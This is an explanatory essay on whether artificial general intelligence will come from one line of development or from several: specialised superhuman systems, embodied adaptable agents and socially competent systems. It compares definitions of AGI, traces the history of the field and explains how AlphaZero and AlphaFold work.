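# One path to artificial general intelligence or several: specialised superhuman systems, adaptable agents modelled on living things, and socially competent systems

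## What it would mean for the paths to general intelligence to diverge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in the details. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead sets it at outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes in comparing company definitions. Narrow AI is built for one task or one family of tasks, and can be far better at them than any person. *Pathways to AGI* points out that search engines surpassed every individual human at recalling facts at least a decade ago, yet nobody has ever described one as AGI.

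Many people speak of AGI as a single goal that one line of development, today mainly large general models, will reach. The alternative to this single-path view is divergence, a lasting split in which different abilities come from systems with different aims, designs and training. The apparent differences between playing chess, crossing an icy street and consoling a friend give divergence some initial appeal, but they are weak evidence for it because one human brain can do all three.

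Developers build nearly all of these systems by training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model's outputs score better against examples or a goal. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward or penalty as its score, and shifts towards the actions that earned rewards. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) explains that developers can then adapt it to other jobs, such as answering medical questions. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change in response to an action, so a system that has one can simulate a plan before acting and learn from the simulation.

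### Three branches

Narrow superhuman optimisation means exceeding the best people at a task with a clear measure of success. In chess, the standard example, a modern program such as Stockfish generates the legal moves from the current position, then the legal replies to each, and so on many moves deep. It scores the positions at the end of these lines, works backwards assuming each side picks its best option, and plays the move that secures the best score. Writing a program much stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is no longer particularly difficult, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The same program cannot play draughts. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such systems "savant" AI, a term taken up in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*,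 meaning that they are superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere.

Adaptable agents keep learning from their own actions and cope with situations nobody prepared them for, as animals do. Most researchers in this branch think this requires embodiment, a real or simulated body through which the system senses and acts. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, describe a small example by Paul Verschure's group, in which an agent in a virtual environment has internal needs such as heat and hydration. In one scenario it moved about an open field as a laboratory rodent would; in another it had to adapt its navigation. Its control system trades the needs off against one another to keep the whole agent stable, rather than holding each variable at a set value separately. Biologists call this form of regulation allostasis. The agent kept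 a robust balance even when stressful surroundings made its needs harder to meet. The designers supplied those needs, so the agent is far from an animal that sets its own goals, but its internal state drives it from moment to moment, and a chess program has nothing comparable.

Socially competent systems understand people, cooperate with them and follow their norms over time. Fluent conversation is only part of this, though it can be mistaken for the whole. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is a more demanding case. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so a player nobody trusts tends to lose. Cicero's planning program predicted what the other players would do and used those predictions to choose moves and proposals, while a language model wrote the messages. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero finished in the top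 10% of those who had played more than once.

### Three claims under one word

Cicero is hard to assign to one path. Its setting is social, its planning resembles that of a game engine, and it plays only one game. Its classification depends on whether one sorts systems by goal, method or finished product, and the argument about divergence is ambiguous in the same way.

It is easy to show that researchers pursue different goals. Chess engine developers want their program to win games. Several of the editors working with Markose hold that general intelligence arises from the need to keep a living body going in changing and often hostile conditions, so they are interested in machines with needs of their own. It is nearly as easy to show that researchers use different methods, though the differences are becoming less clear. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) write in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine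 Intelligence* that recent language models grew out of the passive intake of large quantities of data, but that self-play, active learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback are already making such systems more interactive.

Neither observation contradicts the single-path view, because laboratories with different aims and techniques could all contribute to one kind of system. The view would be wrong if the finished systems stayed separate, so that the best chess player, the best household robot and the best companion remained different machines.

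Research programmes with different goals and methods can still arrive at the same product, as they have with robots built on language models. Roboticists want machines that grasp, carry and clean, so they gather demonstrations, simulator runs and readings of joint positions, while language researchers want useful text and gather text. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, engineers are already repurposing language models for robotics by adding vision, sound and signals about the body's position. PaLM-E, which researchers at Google and the Technical University of Berlin presented in 2023, works this way. It takes in camera images and sensor readings alongside words, and it can output an answer to a question or a list of steps for a robot to carry out.

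Two systems can also share a method and still develop in different directions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has remained a specialist even though it relies on attention, the same mechanism that language models use to weigh which parts of an input bear on which others.

Whether finished systems stay separate probably depends on the drawbacks of combining them. If training one model on everything makes it worse at some tasks, which researchers call negative transfer, or makes it too expensive to run, there will still be reason to use specialists. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that designers who fit a system to human expectations may also have to give up some superhuman abilities, but they offer no measurements of this. Pezzulo and Levin lean the other way, also speculatively. Networks with different designs, training and kinds of data appear to develop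 similar internal representations, perhaps because the structure of the world allows only a narrow range of good solutions. They concede that shared training data could be a more trivial explanation. Even if the deeper explanation is right, similar representations would make merging systems easier without giving anyone a reason to do it.

Talk of several "pathways" need not imply divergence either. Genewein and colleagues list four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new algorithms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. By superintelligence they mean a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working for years. All four pathways lead to such a system, and they can run at the same time and compound.

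Composite systems are harder to classify. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a society of specialist models, with mechanisms for resolving conflicts and passing information among them, that might deliver many of the useful properties of AGI without a single all-knowing model. People would use the system as one product, but its components would differ in training and perhaps in design. The paths would therefore diverge in how the components are built but converge in the product people use.

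### How the three traditions began

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered early forms of all three paths before the field had a name. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* imagines giving a machine television cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it roam the countryside to learn. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. He proposed starting with a brain more or less without a body and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these because it is the most human, but worried that it depended too much on sense organs and movement, a concern people still debate.

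Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed a conversational test in which a machine does well if a questioner who communicates with it in writing cannot reliably tell it from a person. At the end of the paper, he considered starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine good sense organs and then teaching it English. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

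John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They had a single ambition, which started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They hoped to make a significant advance that summer in at least one of four areas: language, abstraction, problem-solving and self-improvement.

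Much of the celebrated progress that followed was narrower and came in games, whose rules can be programmed and whose results nobody disputes. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program came close to the best human players in the early 1990s, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), this tradition treats intelligence as competitive, individual reasoning. The survey contrasts it with the view that the distinctively human parts of intelligence emerge from constant interaction with other people, in evolution and in childhood.

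Around 1990 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the priority given to abstract reasoning. He argued that builders should start with movement and sensing, because evolution took far longer to produce these than to produce chess players. His robots had no central map of the world. They consisted of simple units that ran in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* explains that such a design produces coherent behaviour because the units share a body. Their outputs move the body, the movement changes what the sensors register, and the new readings change the outputs in turn. Physics and the body's geometry constrain this loop.

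The social tradition had an unpromising start with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It used simple rules to turn users' typed sentences back into questions, and some users thought it understood them. Pezzulo and colleagues cite this "ELIZA effect" as a warning about today's fluent models. The tradition took a more physical form in the late 1990s, when Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that responded to people's faces and tones of voice with expressions of its own. She built it in Brooks's laboratory, so the social and embodied traditions were closely linked from early on.

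The contrast between "narrow" and "general" AI came last. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, most accounts credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term AGI around 2002, in opposition to narrow AI. The distinction made sense when "AI" had come to mean programs for reading handwriting or playing chess. It fits large language models less well, and Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* questions whether there is any sense in which today's AI is not already general.

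### Who drew the three-way division

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston come closest to describing this three-way split. They propose that future robots and other embodied AI could continue to train passively on large collections of human data, learn by acting on their physical surroundings, or learn in the company of people. They present these routes as options for builders and do not predict that the field will split among them. The routes also don't match the three branches. Passive training at scale is close to the single-path view and has little to do with narrow specialists. They place superhuman performance under physical interaction because, they argue, a system that generates its own experience is no longer limited by human data. Learning with people is an extension of learning by interaction, with no sharp border between them.

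Pezzulo and Levin, who are mainly interested in design principles from biology, give a similar list in their introduction and add the question of how closely to imitate the brain. They too are asking which methods might work best. Other threefold schemes divide different things. Rosenbloom's *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) distinguishes acting rationally in the moment, learning over a lifetime, and a "full-spectrum" intelligence that includes language, collaboration and social life. These closely resemble the three branches, but each level contains the one below it, so they are layers of a single system. Goldfeder and colleagues, who doubt that even people have general intelligence, sort definitions of AGI into three clusters, according to whether they emphasise learning, matching human cognition or economic value.

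The three branches therefore classify systems by what they are for, and none of these authors offers the division as a forecast. Even the classification can be challenged. Markose and colleagues use only two categories, narrow statistical AI and a general intelligence that is both embodied and social. A paper in their collection, by Caucke and colleagues, gives a reason for keeping embodiment and social ability together. It argues that human social cognition depends on some degree of individual autonomy, so a remotely controlled robot does not engage in it at all. Pezzulo and colleagues make the related point that people's social knowledge is part of their model of the world from the outset, rather than added later to a finished, non-social model. If machines work the same way, the adaptable and social branches are one branch, and the only split left to debate is between that branch and the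 specialised systems.

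## Whether "general intelligence" names a single target

The single-path view assumes that AGI is a single target. Published definitions of AGI differ enough that one system could meet some of them and fail others, so people may disagree about paths partly because they are aiming at different targets.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sort definitions of general intelligence by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or need only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", so its definition requires a system to do the tasks already and covers important human ones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes a system that can do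 nearly any cognitive task a person can, which includes unpaid work but excludes physical work. The engineer Steve Wozniak's coffee test includes physical work, since it requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that choices about what counts as AGI are choices about what is worth building, even when researchers present them as technical. Physical tasks, for example, seem no harder to test than mental ones, so leaving them out needs some other reason. The definition also affects whether different paths to AGI count as having diverged. If it excludes physical tasks, a text model could reach AGI while household robots remained poor, so reaching AGI would not show whether the paths had joined.

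### Success in every possible environment

The widest definition is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action, so it also sets the goal. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)),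 so each extra bit halves its weight. The weighted sum of V over all environments in E is Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights have to be unequal because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights.

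A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments: "fixed button", where the same one of ten buttons always gives a reward; "moving button", where the rewarded button shifts one place each turn; and chess. The specialist is a chess program that presses buttons at random. The generalist is a simple program that learns the button games by trial and error but hardly ever wins at chess. K depends on the "reference machine", the computer that runs the programs, so the table gives weights for two reference machines.

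| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed button | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Moving button | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Chess | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

On machine A, the specialist scores 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.11, and the generalist scores about 0.55. Machine B has chess as a built-in instruction, so a one-bit program describes chess, while the button games take five and six bits. On this machine the same specialist beats the same generalist by 0.50 to 0.08. With equal weights of one third, the generalist leads again, by 0.50 to 0.40.

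Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a learner that merely records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. They knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

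Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, and they call the measure "entirely subjective". For any policy that a computer can run, some reference machine gives that policy almost the highest possible score. Another gives almost the lowest possible score to AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights. Their method puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it.

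Nobody would choose such a contrived machine by accident, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies a bias that arises even without one. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. Describing the rules of chess would probably take more than 100 bits, and describing a hospital ward would take far more. An agent could therefore score far higher than others on universal intelligence and still be of little use.

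Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure as infeasible because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment, and they add that it stresses ability over adaptation. Both objections are slightly unfair. The formula gives agents a score and doesn't require them to be strong everywhere, and an agent usually has to learn to collect reward because it doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. The practical objection is stronger, since no program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward.

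### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the old. He argues that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can increase it by adding built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

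Chollet makes the idea exact by separating the "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the task presents a situation, the system supplies a program that responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system revises itself before supplying the next program. A tester then freezes the last program and tries it on new situations. If two systems began with the same knowledge and had the same practice, the more intelligent is the one whose program does better. A training algorithm that can produce players for many games is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished player of one game is a skill program. One general system could therefore produce many specialised programs.

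Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks the range of tasks has to be human, because people would not value, or even recognise, an intelligence whose tasks had nothing in common with theirs. His ARC puzzles apply this idea by requiring only basic knowledge that people seem to have from birth, such as a sense of objects and small numbers.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already asked whether a child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid, is more or less intelligent than the adult. They think the answer depends on the time scale, because the adult would be better at designing a bridge this week but the child might be better if the design could wait twenty years.

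### An educated adult as the yardstick

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mostly test what a system can already do, though they count retaining new information as a skill. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for clusters in more than a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

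GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the pattern of scores across abilities is of more lasting interest than the totals. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers can partly hide that gap with a very long working memory that can hold an entire codebase, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

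An average can also hide the gap. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain together, and compares different ways of averaging the scores. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, so GPT-5's single zero would turn its 57% into 0%. The weights are a problem here, as they were in Legg and Hutter's formula, even with an agreed list of tasks.

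People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g, or "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this research. It might not have helped them much, because correlated scores can come from one common cause or from many other arrangements of causes, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues stress. For machines, an obvious candidate for a common cause is the computing power used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a variety of abilities rose closely with it. This gives some support to the single-path view, because increasing one input improves many abilities, but it can improve them very unevenly, as GPT-5's profile shows.

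The list of ten also fits the three branches badly. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch, and they divide social ability among common-sense knowledge, recognising facial expressions and reasoning about other people's beliefs instead of listing it separately. A system could therefore score 100% without having a body or being tested on whether it can cooperate with a colleague for a year.

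### Whether people are general

Definitions that use people as the standard for generality assume that people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues deny it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, so the things people find easy are the things that mattered for survival, and need not be simple.
2. At tasks that did not matter for survival, even the best people are weak by any standard other than a human one.
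3. There are tasks that people cannot learn to do well at all.
4. Human intelligence, including the human ability to learn new skills, is therefore specialised.

The evidence for the evolutionary premise is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, explain this by the age of the abilities. Brains have had more than a billion years of evolution to become good at perception, movement and staying alive, but abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old. People tie their shoelaces without thinking, although it involves many millions of signals from the muscles, the eyes and the organs of balance. Arithmetic takes their full attention, and they are still far worse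 at it than a calculator. So the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is. The paradox is weaker evidence about the range of human abilities, since people can both walk and play chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues next use the example of chess, arguing that Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by comparison with other people, because programs play far better. This confuses how well a system does something with how many things it can do. Carlsen would lose to a chess program, but he can also do other things, such as drive. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Musser distinguishes skill from generality, describing pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

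The strongest evidence concerns tasks that people cannot learn to do well. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, but Chollet's examples are better because they need no special sense organs. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

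Chollet compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, though they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. He concludes that such abilities are general, "but only in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it doesn't seem to be one, because "general" can mean broad without meaning unlimited, as it does in "general store". The two papers agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whether generality can come in degrees.

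Hassabis raised a different objection in a December 2025 post on X, which Elon Musk endorsed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argued that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. General intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory) can. Hassabis holds that brains have this ability and are "extremely general".

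Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains approximate Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their intelligence feels general to them because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

Both arguments apply too widely. A laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, given the right program, so this capacity does not separate a general mind from other machines. Every finite system, including any that Goldfeder and colleagues hope to see, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern worth learning, so the No Free Lunch theorem, which averages over all of them, settles little here. People usually want to know how broadly a system can learn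 within the range of problems somebody cares about. By that measure, humans look fairly general, with some odd gaps.

If human intelligence is specialised, copying the human mind would be a less obvious goal for the field. But that would not show that the three approaches have separate targets, because one specialised human brain can still play chess, walk on icy streets and comfort grieving friends.

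### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The researchers would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, because the list would never end.

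Speed is easier to measure than universal intelligence, but someone has to choose the units and when to start timing. Suppose one system reaches superhuman skill at reading X-rays in a day on ten thousand chips, and another takes a month on a single chip. The first is thirty times faster in elapsed time but uses over three hundred times as much computing. If it had already trained on millions of similar scans, it might hardly have adapted at all. Unlike Chollet's definition, the stated measure of SAI doesn't correct for prior knowledge and experience, although Goldfeder and colleagues do mention acquiring skills under realistic resource constraints.

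The word "useful" is a bigger problem. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and call the choice largely separate from their argument. It is hard to see how it can be separate, because utility determines which tasks outside the human range count, as the weights do in Legg and Hutter's formula. If utility means economic value, SAI is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that it concerns learning tasks rather than doing them. If it means anything that anyone might want, SAI is closer to universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues fault some other definitions for offering no clear way to assess progress, but their own has the same problem, because nobody can draw a fair sample of tasks from a set without a boundary.

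SAI also looks a good deal like general intelligence. Its range includes every task people can do, as in many of the definitions its proponents reject, and other tasks too. Their best defence is that the system need not master all those tasks at once, but only be able to specialise when a task comes along. This is a real difference, but it still leaves the learner general and makes only its products specialised. In Chollet's terms, the adaptable learner is the intelligent system, and the superhuman chess player and protein folder are skill programs that it produces.

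So SAI is compatible with developing the learner along a single path and ending up with many separate machines. It would support the idea of several paths more clearly if fast learning itself required different designs for different kinds of task. Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards this view, as they expect adaptation to need a hierarchy of varied models and describe the brain as a system of systems. But the definition of SAI does not require different designs, and a system of systems in one brain is not an obvious case of separate paths.

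### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think the field has already reached the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues want to retire. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four researchers work, explains that they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within them. They do not require a human-like design or superhuman ability, nor do they require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has.

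They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading language models had reached the middle level. To the objection that these models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. But Hawking had walked and handled objects for two decades before he fell ill, so his case shows that a mind can survive the loss of movement, not that it can develop without movement.

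In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have mistaken test scores for flexibility and have weakened the meaning of AGI. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they can reason flexibly beyond that task. In one study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but stayed confident when people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

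Their appeal to history is awkward because they cite Legg and Hutter for the established meaning of intelligence, yet Legg and Hutter state that they do not care what goes on inside an agent so long as it performs well in many environments. The point about range still holds, because fixed tests sample few environments and high scores on them are weak evidence of competence in unfamiliar ones. The list of things that models cannot do describes the systems of early 2026 and needs checking against later ones.

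In a shorter reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting text, so nobody needs to suppose the models are intelligent to explain their output. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. No engineered system seems able to meet this standard, since whatever it did would follow from its mechanism. The standard also seems to imply that humans would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works.

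Other critics object to the framing. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. No test score is likely to persuade people who reject that theory. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and notes that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

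Sliding between definitions matters because it changes which systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates this with the standard of a well-educated adult. If AGI means matching such a person across the full range of abilities, the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not qualify. Only a few months later, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models did qualify, because they required breadth and depth but allowed gaps.

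In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. The people Musser interviewed still disagreed, and more capable models may not resolve their disagreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that there is no fixed limit to what one can ask them to do. Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. A model that did everything people do, but only after reading the entire internet, would meet Agüera y Arcas's standard, which is what a system can do, but not Bach's, which is how well it learns.

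## How narrow superhuman systems work and where they fail

Researchers who disagree about what general intelligence means still agree that machines far exceed people at some single tasks, because results in tasks like chess leave little room for interpretation. Such tasks usually meet three conditions. Their objective is measurable, so a program can score every attempt without human judgment. Trials are easy to run or past examples are plentiful. At each step, the system chooses from a limited set of actions or can narrow a huge set to a few promising ones.

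Chess meets all three conditions unusually well. The rules determine who won, a computer can play a game in seconds, and a typical position offers a few dozen legal moves. The whole game still has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, so the limit that matters is on the choices at each step. Consoling a friend meets none of them, because nobody can score it reliably or practise it a million times, and almost anything might be the right thing to say.

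### AlphaZero's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without any human games to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, P, as a first guess at which moves are good, and gives the position a value, v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

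Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one walks down a tree of possible continuations, and at every position along the way it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

n is the number of earlier simulations that tried this move from this position, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Q is the average value of the positions those n simulations reached, for the player choosing the move. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this exploration.

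Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have already passed through a position with three legal moves.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation takes B, even though A has the higher probability and the better average. When the simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. If the estimate is 0.65, B's average rises to 0.27 and B gets the next simulation too. If it is −0.75, B's average falls to 0.20 and its sum to 0.34, so the search goes back to A.

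Suppose A ends up with 300 of the 800 simulations, B with 460 and C with 40. These shares, 0.375, 0.575 and 0.05, are usually a better guide than the network's original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because they take account of what happens further down the tree. The program picks its move in proportion to them and plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, z, of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

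(z − v)² − Σ π log P

where π stands for the search's shares and the sum runs over the moves. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its probabilities approach the search's shares. In the example, the second part is 1.00 before training and would be 0.84 if the network matched the shares exactly. A better network then makes the next searches better, and these produce better games to learn from.

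AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network and kept their fast search, so the two designs have partly merged.

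Silver and colleagues report giving AlphaZero little knowledge beyond the rules. The network's layout matches the grid of the board, the usual number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration, and games end at a fixed maximum length. Nearly all other settings were the same for the three games. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong.

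But only the training procedure is general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot take in a shogi position, because it is built for an 8 × 8 board and shogi is played on a 9 × 9 board. The networks' outputs also differ in size, covering 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi.

### Proteins, proofs and programs

AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein, a chain of amino acids, will fold. Its objective is measurable, but trials are slow, since finding the structure of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. It therefore learns from a public database of about 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out, rather than by playing a game, and it uses no tree search. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, starts by collecting similar chains from other species. If two positions in the chain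 tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises the entries by considering three positions at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A final stage places each amino acid in space as a small rigid piece.

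In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

Much of this design depends on facts about proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold as the archetype of what targeting a single task can achieve. They also expect builders to need less knowledge of proteins as computing power grows, although a system would still gain from concentrating on proteins. AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, fits this expectation fairly well. Its design is less specialised because it replaced the stage that placed rigid pieces with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible arrangement and is also the basis of many image generators. It also covers DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins.

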